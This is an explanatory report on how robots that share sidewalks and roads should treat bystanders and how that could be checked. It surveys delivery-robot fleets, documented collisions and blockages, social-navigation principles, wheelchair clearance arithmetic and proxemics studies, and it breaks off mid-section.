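# Respect for bystanders in robots that share public space: how to specify it and how to check it

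## Which robots share public space, and who are their bystanders?

A sidewalk robot is a small wheeled machine, usually a delivery robot, that travels mainly on pedestrian paths at about walking speed. Several thousand now carry meals and groceries through cities and university campuses in the United States, Europe and South Korea. Security robots patrol parking lots and shopping streets, and driverless taxis and delivery vans share the roads with everyone else. All these machines move among bystanders, people near a robot who are not its users, customers or operators.

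Most encounters between robots and bystanders are undramatic. A delivery robot and a pedestrian meet on a sidewalk too narrow for both to keep their path and speed, so one of them must slow down, swerve or stop. Engineers have to decide in advance how much of that adjustment the robot should make, and therefore how much delivery delay to accept for the pedestrian's safety, right of way or comfort. Cities and bystanders then need a way to check whether the robot behaves as its makers intended.

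Josh Robertson, who lives in Chicago, was on a walk with family when a robot with bright headlights came towards them, and "we instinctively got out of its way" (CBS News, *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*). *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) reports on more than 120 hours of fieldwork in two districts of Seoul, much of it spent walking beside delivery robots. The robots play the message "Hello, I'm delivering, let me pass", and people routinely yield. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), which also draws on walks alongside robots, describes this as a one-sided courtesy that people keep extending to the machines.

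### The machines and the people who steer them

Delivery robots are the most widely deployed robots in public places, according to *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024). They are lighter than most vehicles but heavier than most things people expect to meet on a sidewalk. A robot from Starship Technologies, the company with the largest fleet, weighs about 23 kg empty and up to 33 kg loaded, according to Dustbot's third-party listing, *How Starship Technologies Built the World's Largest Delivery Robot Fleet*. Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics, the two companies in Chicago's trial, told CBS News that their robots cannot exceed 5 miles per hour (8 km/h) and slow down near pedestrians. That is a jogging pace for most people, so even a robot that obeys the limit can overtake nearly everyone on the sidewalk.

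Cameras do much of the sensing. Each Coco robot has five, constantly on. Coco adds laser sensors, and Serve combines several kinds of sensor so that one can catch what another misses, as GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026) explains. (GRASP is a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania.)

The distinction between sidewalk robots and road vehicles is becoming less clear. Jones (2026), in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally*, reported that Coco's newest model, Coco 2, can also use streets and bike lanes where the law allows, at up to 13 miles per hour (21 km/h). Driverless delivery vans and taxis are a different class, with the mass and speed of ordinary motor traffic. Delivery robots have to get past pedestrians, whereas security robots are there to watch the people around them, and people may mind that even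 when the robot keeps out of their way.

Remote operators watch or steer robots from elsewhere, but how much they control these machines is harder to establish than the machines' speed. *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (Starship Technologies, 2026) describes the company's robots as working at "Level 4 without active human supervision". On the scale of the engineering body SAE, Level 4 means that the system does all the driving within set conditions and needs nobody ready to take over. Serve designs its fleet for the same level, according to The Robot Report. Human "pilots" guided Coco's earlier robots, and Coco Robotics (2026) presented Coco 2 as the move to full autonomy.

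These are the companies' own descriptions, and practice on the street has been more mixed. In spring 2026, both Serve and Coco still had remote operators who monitored and helped control their Chicago robots, as GRASP Lab notes, and an operator's decision sent a Coco robot through a glass bus shelter that March. In Plant Automation Technology's *Coco Robotics Brings Autonomous Delivery*, Coco puts its staffing at roughly one full-time operations job for every ten robots, including charging and maintenance, so staff cannot be steering every robot all the time. In Seoul, Cheon and Shin found staff in casual clothes and face masks who quietly followed the supposedly autonomous robots on foot, adjusting their routes and speed with handheld controllers. A pedestrian who meets such a robot cannot tell whether software or a person chose to keep going. Anyone judging the software by the robot's behavior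 has the same problem, since a person with a controller may have made a considerate swerve.

### How many there are

Starship Technologies reports more than 3,000 robots at about 300 locations in eight countries, making more than 125,000 road crossings a day, or about forty per robot. At each crossing, a robot may meet a driver, a cyclist or a pedestrian. The mix of bystanders is changing, as the company plans to move over 1,200 robots from American campuses to grocery delivery in Europe and the United States. Its chief executive has called the early campus sites closed, controlled environments, and people on a campus are younger and more used to the robots than people outside a supermarket.

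Coco had roughly 1,000 robots in April 2026, spread over Los Angeles, Miami, Chicago, Jersey City, Helsinki and Turku (Gioino, 2026, *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*). Serve Robotics (2026) reports in its second-quarter results that it has deployed more than 2,000 robots since 2021. On an average day from April to June, only 792 were making deliveries, including indoor machines, up from 160 a year earlier. This daily average is a better starting point than total deployments for estimating how often bystanders meet Serve's robots, and the 9,809 hours a day for which the robots were available is better still.

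Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the largest American fleet of robotic road vehicles. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 8,000 by the end of that year (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). According to the California regulator's data, nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives are without a passenger, so no user is aboard to object to how the car treats a pedestrian (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

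### The bystander

Research on human-robot interaction developed in laboratories, with volunteers who had come to use a robot. Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Sirkin and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Forgotten in HRI* that the field should also study people who find themselves near a robot without seeking to interact with it. They named this group "incidentally copresent persons", or InCoPs. Their call for papers used the delivery robot as its shared example and listed negotiating right of way among the behaviours to study. Papers that have adopted the term include *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of transit spaces, and *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), which defines bystanders as people with no prior intention to engage with the robot.

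Users and bystanders differ in more than intention. A user has ordered something, expects the robot, benefits from it and can stop ordering if it behaves badly. A bystander has a few seconds' notice and no instructions, usually gets no benefit, and can opt out only by stepping aside or taking another street. Whether this lack of consent creates stronger duties is a separate ethical question. The role depends on the encounter, so someone who collects dinner from one robot is a bystander to the next robot along the block.

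Some people are borderline cases. Restaurant staff who load the food are closer to users, since they deal with the robot as part of their job. The street sweepers, couriers and leaflet distributors whom Cheon and Shin interviewed are bystanders because they didn't choose to share the sidewalk with robots, but they do so every working day and have far more contact with them than any passer-by. In Coco's cities, an app called BlindSquare can now give blind pedestrians spoken warnings about obstacles that the robots have logged. These pedestrians benefit from the fleet but are still bystanders when a robot comes towards them.

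The difference also matters for measurement. Standard models of technology acceptance are based on whether people find a product useful and intend to use it, which makes little sense for someone who only walks past. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) instead used "existence acceptance", a concept from earlier work that means passive approval of a robot's presence in a shared space. They showed 345 people in Germany and Japan a picture of a cleaning robot with a description of an encounter, and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. The average answers were high, at 5.74 out of 7 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan, and trust and social norms were the strongest positive influences in both countries. Because respondents saw only a picture and a description, the survey measures goodwill towards the idea of a robot, which may not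 last through a month of stepping around one.

### Injury, passage and unease

A bystander has at least three interests at stake, and a robot can harm one without harming the others. The most obvious interest is bodily safety. Another is being able to walk, wheel or stand where one intended, without a detour or a wait. The third is ease of mind, which a robot can disturb without touching or blocking anybody, for instance by coming up silently from behind. Robertson's family suffered no injury, but they gave up their path, and Robertson began to feel uneasy about what would happen as more robots arrived.

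Protecting one of a bystander's interests can harm another. A robot that stops whenever a person comes near is unlikely to run into anyone, but if it stops in the middle of a narrow sidewalk, it blocks a wheelchair user who cannot step off the curb. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* raises the concern that delivery robots may obstruct walkways in this way. Similarly, a spoken warning keeps the robot from surprising people, but it also amounts to a demand that they move.

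Injuries are also easier to document than other effects on bystanders, because they tend to leave a medical bill, a video or an insurance claim. When someone steps aside for a robot, there is no record unless an observer counts it. Unease is even harder to measure, because a researcher has to ask about it or infer it from how people move. A safety record based on reported collisions can therefore be accurate and still miss most of what bystanders put up with.

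### What a considerate robot would do

Social navigation is engineers' term for robot movement towards a destination that takes account of the people nearby. The fullest attempt to define it is *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023), which came out of a 2022 symposium. The paper defines a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while modifying its behaviour so that the experience of those around it "is not degraded or is even enhanced".

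Taken literally, that standard is severe. A robot fails it if a pedestrian has to step off the sidewalk to let it by, because the pedestrian's walk is then slightly worse. Elsewhere, the same work gives a looser standard, that the robot should achieve its goals while enabling others to achieve theirs. The robot meets this one because the pedestrian still gets home. Much of the disagreement about sidewalk robots concerns cases like this, which fail the first standard but meet the second.

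Francis and colleagues break the definition down into eight principles.

| Principle | What it asks of the robot | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Do not harm people, other robots or the surroundings | Not running over a toe |
| Comfort | Do not cause annoyance or stress | Keeping a distance, moving smoothly, not cutting people off |
| Legibility | Move so that others can tell where it is going | Shifting clearly to one side before passing |
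| Politeness | Be considerate in movement and in signals | "Excuse me" when a tight corridor forces a close pass |
| Social competency | Follow social norms and the law | Keeping to the side that local people keep to |
| Understanding other agents | Predict what others will do and make room for it | Recognising that two people are in conversation before passing between them |
| Proactivity | Act first to prevent or end a deadlock | Proposing that a person enter the elevator first |
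| Contextual appropriateness | Fit the behaviour to the situation | Passing closer in a narrow corridor than in an open hall |

Francis and colleagues explain that, in mathematical terms, the first seven principles are extra objectives for the robot to pursue alongside its main task, while the eighth, context, sets how much each of them counts at a given moment. Their clearest example is a hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor, where success matters more than politeness. Few people would object to that, but the case is much weaker for a robot carrying somebody's lunch, and Francis and colleagues suggest that a delivery robot should arguably keep further from people than a guide robot does. The principles don't specify how much further, or how much delay would be acceptable. Whoever picks the weights decides that trade-off, and in a commercial fleet that is normally the company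 whose deliveries are at stake.

Safety has an unclear place in this scheme. Francis and colleagues call it a minimal requirement, which suggests that no amount of progress can justify violating it, yet they also list it among the objectives that may be given more or less weight depending on context. An engineer has to choose one treatment or specify which harms are ruled out entirely and which risks can be weighed against other objectives.

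### How a planner chooses, and how anyone could check it

These choices take effect in the planner, the software that chooses a robot's path and speed. It uses a map to pick the route for the whole trip. Coco's robots spend about a week driving around a new city to record ramps, poles and narrow paths, Jones reported, and they keep adding obstacles afterwards. A toppled e-scooter might stay on the shared map for six hours, and construction work for a week, according to Gioino. Keeping robots off the narrowest sidewalks when planning routes would prevent many awkward encounters with bystanders.

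For the next few seconds of travel, a typical planner works from the sensors. It estimates where each nearby person is and where they will probably go, and generates a set of possible movements. It discards any that break a hard constraint, a condition that it may not break however much progress that would bring. Each remaining movement gets a number from a cost function, a formula that adds up such things as delay and closeness to people, and the robot starts on the one with the lowest number. A moment later the planner does it all again, because the people have moved. (Some robots instead learn to copy recorded human steering, with no such formula written out.)

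On the narrow sidewalk, the robot's options might be to hold course, to slow down and keep close to the wall, or to stop. Holding course causes the least delay, so the planner will choose it unless the formula penalizes crowding the pedestrian heavily enough. If the planner predicts that the pedestrian will step aside, it can favor holding course even more, because that option then appears safe as well as fast.

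Specifying a robot's behaviour means stating beforehand what it should do, and checking means gathering evidence of what it did. A good specification makes checking possible. Serve and Coco say that their robots never exceed 5 miles per hour, which anyone with a speed gun can test. They also say that the robots slow down near pedestrians, but nobody can test this because the companies don't say how near or to what speed. Coco's cameras already record a vast number of sidewalk encounters, but nobody can count the failures among them until somebody decides how close is too close and how long a person should have to wait for a robot to move.

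## What has gone wrong on real streets, and for whom?

Robot companies hold most of the footage of encounters between robots and bystanders, and they publish little of it. The public record consists of police reports, lawsuits, news stories and videos taken by passers-by. It leans towards dramatic events, but it is detailed enough to tell different failures apart. Some robots have struck or tripped people. Some have misread their surroundings, for example by driving into a pane of glass. Others have blocked people's way, which can be dangerous for a wheelchair user in the middle of a road.

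### Robots that hit people

In one of the earliest known injuries, on 7 July 2016, a K5 security robot knocked down a 16-month-old boy at a shopping center in Palo Alto. The K5, made by the Californian company Knightscope, is about 1.5 m tall and weighs 136 kg. The boy's parents said that the robot hit his head, kept moving after he fell and ran over his right foot, which swelled. Knightscope apologized but said that the robot had swerved to avoid the boy and he ran backwards into it. The company added that the robot's sensors had registered no vibration and its motors no obstruction. Those readings don't establish who moved into whom, but if the parents are right about the foot, a robot this heavy can run over a toddler's foot without recording anything unusual.

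A case from Arizona is better documented. On the morning of 22 September 2023, Trudy Perez, then 73, was working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University when a Starship delivery robot crossed in front of her. As she walked behind it, the robot reversed and knocked her down, according to her lawsuit, which KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) summarizes. The campus police officer who responded found her on the ground with lower back pain. The officer's report, Van Buhler's *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident* (2023), is headed "Information Report, No Crime".

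Starship gave the police the robot's video. The officer wrote that after the first impact, the robot drove forward a few feet and then abruptly reversed towards Perez again while she was still on the ground. The officer saw no vehicle trying to enter the garage at that point, and nothing else in front of the robot that might explain the second reversal. The robot waited a while and then left, almost driving into the path of a car. These passages of the report are preserved in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI systems.

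404 Media, the news site that first obtained the report, highlighted that a Starship employee had afterward asked for Perez's details to offer her the company's insurance information and "promo codes" for the delivery service. Starship said the robot had come into contact with a pedestrian "at extremely low speed".

FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) reports that Perez's complaint alleges negligence and strict product liability. Under strict liability, a maker can owe damages for a defective product even if nobody was careless. Perez says she suffered a spinal fracture and lifelong impairment, while the officer recorded back pain and a cut on her arm. An officer can easily miss a fracture, so the two accounts don't contradict each other, but the court may have to decide which injuries the fall caused. What a remote operator saw may also matter. Josh Kolsrud, an attorney,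 told KYMA that Arizona law requires a human to monitor these robots.

Two cyclists blame robots from Avride, a company that makes deliveries for Uber Eats. One of them, Conor Shannon, collided with a robot in October 2025 while riding in a bike lane in Jersey City, New Jersey. A witness, Sarah Ahern, told News 12 that the robot pulled into the street directly in front of Shannon, who suffered a broken shoulder and a head injury. The case became widely known in May 2026, when Shannon's lawyer, Adam Lederman, accused Avride of "beta testing in the real world" in an interview that the Miami Herald carried. Lederman predicted that the company's own records would show that it needs encounters with the public to make its robots safer, but no court has yet tested that claim. As of mid-July, Shannon was planning to sue but had not yet done so, according to *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot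 Company* (Cortright, 2026).

The other cyclist, in Austin, Texas, is suing Avride for $250,000, alleging in an amended complaint that the robot "negligently crossed into the Plaintiff's path" (quoted in Hoodline, 2025). A robot's low top speed gives cyclists limited protection because most of the speed in a collision is their own.

A robot can also hurt people by being low, solid and unexpected. *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, a *Chicago Tribune* story reprinted by Government Technology, reports that in autumn 2025 a 33-year-old man in Chicago tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus, and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve's representative said that the man "simply walked away" with no visible marks, and that the company later processed a claim for him. Both accounts may be true, because someone hurrying for a bus may not notice a cut until later.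 In that case, a camera on the robot would have recorded a man walking off with no visible injury.

What the robots did after the collisions is also troubling. The one in Arizona reversed towards a woman on the ground. Ahern said the one in Jersey City was quick to "try and turn and finish its delivery", and she had to block it with her leg while she took photographs. Most people would expect somebody who knocked a stranger over to stop and help. A delivery robot cannot do much to help, but it can stay still and call a remote operator. Its specification should forbid it to move again until the operator has looked at the scene.

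### Robots that misread their surroundings

On Sunday 22 March 2026, a Serve robot drove into a glass bus shelter in Chicago's West Town neighbourhood and shattered a side panel. Two days later, a Coco robot broke the glass of another shelter in Old Town. Coco said nobody was hurt and agreed to pay for the repair, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1568* (2026). The city also held Serve responsible for the cost of its crash. Both shelters had new glass by Wednesday morning, but a *Tribune* photographer still found shards nearby.

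The crashes looked alike but may have had different causes. Serve later disclosed that all three of its robot's sensor systems failed to detect the glass wall. The company changed how its robots operate near bus shelters and began updating their perception software and hardware, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026). Coco opened an internal investigation into its own crash. Some people online suspected a new positioning system, which Niantic Spatial had trained partly on images from *Pokémon Go* players, but Coco told Popular Science that geolocation had nothing to do with the crash.

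Combining several kinds of sensor, as Serve does, helps only when they fail on different things. Clear glass is difficult for several of them, because much of a laser beam passes through it and a camera records the street behind it. Changing the cost function would not have helped either, because even a planner with a hard constraint against hitting objects can apply it only to those its sensors have found. The safety of someone sitting behind the glass would have depended entirely on detection.

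The local response was mixed. Kyle Lucas of the advocacy group Better Streets Chicago said that the robots "should be sent packing", arguing that no vehicles were smashing shelters on the city's sidewalks before they came. Bayard Elfvin, whose company's security camera recorded the first crash, said, "I just think they have some issues to work out."

The most serious case of this kind happened in Tallinn, Estonia, at about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, when a robot that Starship operates for the delivery platform Bolt entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A city bus driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that Tallinn's municipal transport company, TLT, put the number of injured at up to nine. The bus then hit the robot and pushed it across the road, according to camera footage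 described in *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026).

None of the injured had touched the robot, and many had probably not seen it. A company that counted only the people its robots hit would record no injuries here. The driver is also hard to blame. Hitting a 30 kg robot might have been safer for the passengers than braking, but the driver had only a moment to decide, at dusk or in the dark, and a small object on a crossing could be a child.

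Starship attributed the error to the lighting at night, an illuminated advertisement and how the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes its head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, as saying that "exceptional situations do occur". The company has since routed its robots around the junction while it investigates, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. The AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies* reports that the company has also announced software changes.

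That is a weak defence for a fleet that makes more than 125,000 road crossings a day. If every crossing had a signal and the robots misread one in a million, a robot would cross on red about every eight days. Most of those errors would harm nobody, because no bus would be coming. But illuminated advertisements are common, and avoiding one junction doesn't prevent the same error at others.

The two sides also disagree about what the robot did afterwards. TLT says it left before the police arrived, which may be an offence for a participant in a traffic accident. Starship says that, according to its data, the robot moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. Both accounts could be accurate if the police took longer than that to arrive. Andrei Novikov, a member of TLT's management board, left it to the police to establish the facts. In an earlier collision in the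 city, in April 2020, a robot ran into the right wheel of a turning bus, but no one was injured.

Sometimes the robot itself suffers the worst damage. In March 2022 a Starship robot at Oregon State University became stranded on a railway crossing, and a freight train ran it over. When a slow robot cannot continue, stopping is usually safe, but that depends on where it stops.

### What investigators found on the road

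Nobody has published an independent technical investigation of any of these sidewalk cases, but such investigations exist for road vehicles. The best known concerns the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the night of 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had done.

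The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and it changed the label several times. Each time, it discarded the history of her movement, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would keep crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that its design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. When the software recognized an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid needless hard stops.

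At about 70 km/h (19.4 m/s), the car would cover about 109 m in 5.6 seconds. Braking firmly, at 7 m/s², it would need v²/2a, or roughly 27 m, to stop, so the sensors gave enough warning for it to stop in about a quarter of the available distance. The NTSB named the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

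Herzberg's death is relevant to sidewalk robots because it resulted from an assumption about where bystanders would be. Sidewalk software needs similar assumptions, such as that a person at the curb will wait or that someone ahead will step aside. These assumptions are useful for planning because they are usually right, but relying on them endangers people who don't fit them, such as a wheelchair user travelling in the road because the sidewalk has no ramp.

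A road case similar to the one in Arizona, but more serious, happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m. This second movement made her injuries worse, as the second reversal in Arizona could have done. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

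In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a tall SUV, that the car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h), and that the injuries were minor. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street full of schoolchildren. That depends on more than reaction time, because a car can brake faster than any human could and still have been going too fast for the place.

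### Robots in the way

In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy avenue near the campus. A Starship robot waiting to cross from the other side was blocking the curb ramp she needed to reach the sidewalk, and it did not move. With the lights about to change, Ackerman forced her chair up over the curb next to the ramp, which gave her a painful jolt and could have left her stuck halfway. She described the incident publicly, and the university paused its trial of the robots.

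That robot met the standards of collision avoidance because it waited for its signal, kept still, and touched nobody. But it was blocking the ramp, which was Ackerman's only way onto the sidewalk, so she was left in the road where a person on foot would have stepped around it.

Sidewalks are often too narrow for a robot and a wheelchair to pass each other. On a sidewalk 1.2 m wide, which is about the minimum that US guidelines allow, a robot 0.6 m wide leaves only 0.6 m for the wheelchair, even if it keeps right to one edge. Most wheelchairs are between 0.6 and 0.7 m wide, and their users also need room for their hands and for steering. US accessibility standards therefore set minimum clear widths of about 0.9 m along a route and about 0.8 m at a short pinch point such as a doorway, both of which are more than the robot leaves.

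If a robot has width r and a wheelchair needs a clear width c, the wheelchair can pass a robot at the edge of the sidewalk only if the sidewalk is at least r + c wide. If the robot is in the middle, the sidewalk must be at least r + 2c wide, because the robot splits the remaining space into two equal gaps. With r = 0.6 m and c = 0.9 m, the minimum widths are 1.5 m and 2.4 m.

| Sidewalk width | Gap if the robot is at the edge | Gap on each side if it is in the middle | Can a wheelchair pass? |
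|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m | No |
| 1.5 m | 0.9 m | 0.45 m | Only if the robot is at the edge |
| 1.8 m | 1.2 m | 0.6 m | Only if the robot is at the edge |
| 2.4 m | 1.8 m | 0.9 m | Yes |

These figures favor the robot, because real sidewalks also have poles, trash cans and café tables. Under the US guidelines, sidewalks narrower than about 1.5 m should have wider passing places at least every 60 m or so. A robot that meets a wheelchair between two of these may have to back up as much as 60 m, which takes a minute at 1 m/s. Reversing also endangers anyone behind the robot, as Perez found. It would be better for the robot to look ahead and wait at the passing place, or to take a route that avoids such sidewalks.

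A robot that keeps moving can obstruct people too. In September 2025, a video from West Hollywood, California, showed a Serve robot moving across the path of a wheelchair user who was trying to get by, then stopping, so that the two collided. Two walkers who dodge to the same side can usually sidestep each other, but a wheelchair generally has to turn before it can move sideways, so its user has fewer ways to avoid a collision when a robot moves into the way.

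Interviews suggest that these are not isolated grievances. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, who felt they had to compete with robots for sidewalk space. It also interviewed eight people who work in robotics, who said that companies often address accessibility only after a problem has come up. The incidents fit this pattern, as the fix often followed the news story. The study then brought the two groups together in four design workshops.

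Blind people face a different problem, since they may not know a robot is there. Bhat and Zhao (2022), in *I Was Confused by It; It Was Confused by Me*, interviewed 17 people with visual impairments about robot vacuum cleaners, delivery robots and drones. As bystanders, participants found mobile robots confusing and sometimes frightening, and the lack of perceptible feedback made it hard to tell where a robot was or what it was doing. Blind people cannot see a robot signal its intentions with headlights or by shifting to one side. An interview study this small cannot establish how often such encounters happen, but it can reveal problems that sighted engineers would not run into on their test routes.

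Robots can also get in the way of emergency workers. In April 2026 in Hollywood, two robots, apparently Serve's, met on a sidewalk where police officers, firefighters and paramedics were attending to a man in distress, and stopped in front of each other. One backed out after half a minute, but the other stayed less than a foot from the group until the man left on a stretcher about three minutes later, according to Landymore (2026), in *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident*. The man who filmed the robots said he would have been arrested for standing so close. The robot that stayed may have failed to recognize an emergency, found no path it classified as safe, or been waiting for a remote operator. Each cause would need a different fix, and the video does not show which one applied.

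Several robots together can block a sidewalk that one would not. In early September 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed a cluster of Coco robots filling the sidewalk. Coco said "a sidewalk deployment error" had made several robots change route at once as they left their station for the day. In a statement to ABC7 Chicago, reported in *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), the company apologized to residents and said it had cleared the robots within minutes, corrected the routing and added safeguards. Robot density needs its own limit, because each robot may have behaved acceptably by itself and a test of one robot on an empty sidewalk would have missed the fault.

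### How incidents come to light

Most of these incidents became public because somebody happened to have a camera, a lawyer or a good deal of persistence.

| Incident | How it became public | Explanation available so far |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona State University, 2023 | A police report that a news site obtained a year later | Starship's brief statement, the officer's description of the video and Perez's lawsuit |
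| Jersey City, 2025 | The cyclist, his lawyer and a witness | The lawyer's and the witness's accounts |
| West Town bus shelter, March 2026 | A neighbouring company's security camera | Serve's |
| Hollywood, April 2026 | A passer-by's video | None from the operator |
| Chicago sidewalk, September 2026 | A runner's video | Coco's |
| Tallinn, October 2026 | The transport company and a camera on the bus | Starship's, with facts left for the police to establish |

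When a cause is known at all, it is usually because the company disclosed it. Serve's admission about its sensors was useful and unflattering, so company accounts deserve some trust. But outsiders can rarely check them. After a Starship robot scuffed a car's bumper in Frisco, Texas, in 2020, the company reportedly refused to release the video, though it did give video to the police in Arizona. Even a regulator may receive an incomplete account, as happened in the Cruise case.

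Press reports also get details wrong. *Popular Science* dates the Serve crash to Monday 23 March, a day later than the *Tribune* and the AI Incident Database do. The database files the Arizona collision under September 2024, when the police report became public, so anyone who uses it to count incidents by year will put the collision in the wrong year. Wording also tends to grow more dramatic. Wilkins writes that the Arizona robot allegedly rammed Perez repeatedly as she tried to get up, while the police report describes a single return towards her. In Tallinn, a transport official said half-jokingly that "the robot fled, if you can put it that way", and a headline soon used the verb without the qualification.

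A larger distortion is that people who get out of the way in time seldom appear in the record. It therefore overrepresents people who could not, such as a toddler, a cyclist at speed, a wheelchair user on a ramp or passengers standing in a bus. This bias makes the record a poor guide to how often robots err, though it shows fairly well who is harmed when they do.

Reporting a minor incident can be difficult. After a delivery robot bumped into her in Philadelphia, a woman named Gordon-Washington tried the state's consumer protection bureau, the city's parking authority, the mayor's office, a councilmember's office and the 311 line for city services. The bureau told her that her complaint was "a first", and the parking authority regulated Uber and Lyft but not the robots. A dispatcher suggested filing a police report to get the video, but she thought that would waste police time. The Philadelphia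 Inquirer (2026) found that hers was the first such incident officially reported in Pennsylvania, six years after the state passed its law on delivery robots. Many people would have given up sooner, so this is weak evidence that no earlier incident happened.

Chicago has made complaints easier by creating a 311 category for the robots. Residents have also recorded incidents through a petition against the city's pilot program, which had gathered more than 4,300 signatures and over 1,000 incident entries by May 2026, the Inquirer reported. Coco and Serve had reported only a handful of safety incidents in Chicago for 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk travel. The two totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods, nobody has verified the petition's entries, and people who dislike the robots are the most likely to submit them. A resident may also count being forced off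 the sidewalk as an incident when a company does not. A city could still use the entries to find corners that robots repeatedly block, or places where wheelchair users describe similar encounters, and send somebody there to watch. To calculate a rate from either total, it would also need to know how many people the robots passed without incident.

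## How much room do people want a robot to leave them?

Engineers who need a minimum distance between robots and people often borrow one from the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who coined the word "proxemics" in the 1960s for the study of the distances people keep from one another. Hall described four zones around the body.

| Zone | Distance | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 0 to 0.45 m | Lovers and close family |
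| Personal | 0.45 to 1.2 m | Conversation with friends |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.6 m | Conversation with people who are not friends |
| Public | More than 3.6 m | Speeches |

These zones are a weak basis for a rule about how robots should pass people. Lauckner, Kobiela and Manzey (2014) note in *‘Hey robot, please step back!’* that Hall estimated the distances by eye, in arm lengths, and that his estimates were for "non-contact cultures" such as those of northern and western Europe. The zones also mostly describe people who are talking to each other, whereas a pedestrian passing a robot usually isn't trying to interact with it.

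Two pedestrians typically pass with about 0.75 m between the centers of their bodies. If each is 0.5 m wide, the gap between them is 0.25 m, which is well inside Hall's intimate zone, and neither of them minds. A robot that always kept 1.2 m away would leave nearly five times as much room as strangers leave each other. Perhaps a heavy machine should leave that much, but research on robots would have to show this.

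### Walking up to a robot

The early experiments kept Hall's conversational setting. In *Close Encounters*, Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2005) asked 28 adults in a mock living room to walk towards a PeopleBot, a human-sized, mechanical-looking robot, until they reached a comfortable distance. The robot then drove towards them until they told it to stop. About 40% came within 0.5 m of the robot, and about as many let it come that close to them, the nearest its safety system allowed. About 10% wanted it to stay more than 1.2 m away.

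Lauckner and colleagues report an average distance of 0.71 m when the person approached and 0.88 m when the robot did. They also describe an experiment by Hüttenrauch and colleagues with the same model of robot, in which only about 10% of people came into the intimate zone. Measurement differences may explain part of the gap, since Walters and colleagues read distances off floor markings in a video, to the nearest 25 cm.

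Later researchers studied what makes people stand nearer to a robot or further away. Mumm and Mutlu presented a humanoid robot as likeable or dislikeable, and had it look either at people or away from them. Participants who disliked the robot kept further away when it looked at them more, but gaze made no difference to those who liked it. Takayama and Pantofaru's *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction* (2009) found that people with experience of robots stood closer to them, and that gender and personality also affected distance. *Come Closer* (2023) reports that comfortable distances from a robot receptionist ranged from 0.23 to 2.08 m.

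Few of these influences are consistent across experiments. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) combined 27 studies in a meta-analysis, *How much distance do humans keep towards robots?*, estimating some values from published graphs. Gender, the robot's broad type of appearance, and whether the person or the robot approached had small or inconsistent effects. They called for larger studies that also covered crowding. There is little evidence, for example, for a planner that gives women more room than men.

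### Passing in a corridor

*The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022) reports corridor experiments that are closer to what happens on a sidewalk. In the first, 32 people walked along a corridor 2.2 m wide while Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, came the other way at 0.35 m/s, about a third of a slow walking pace. The planned distance between the centers of the person and the robot ranged from 0.5 to 1.3 m. After each pass, participants rated their comfort from 1 to 7.

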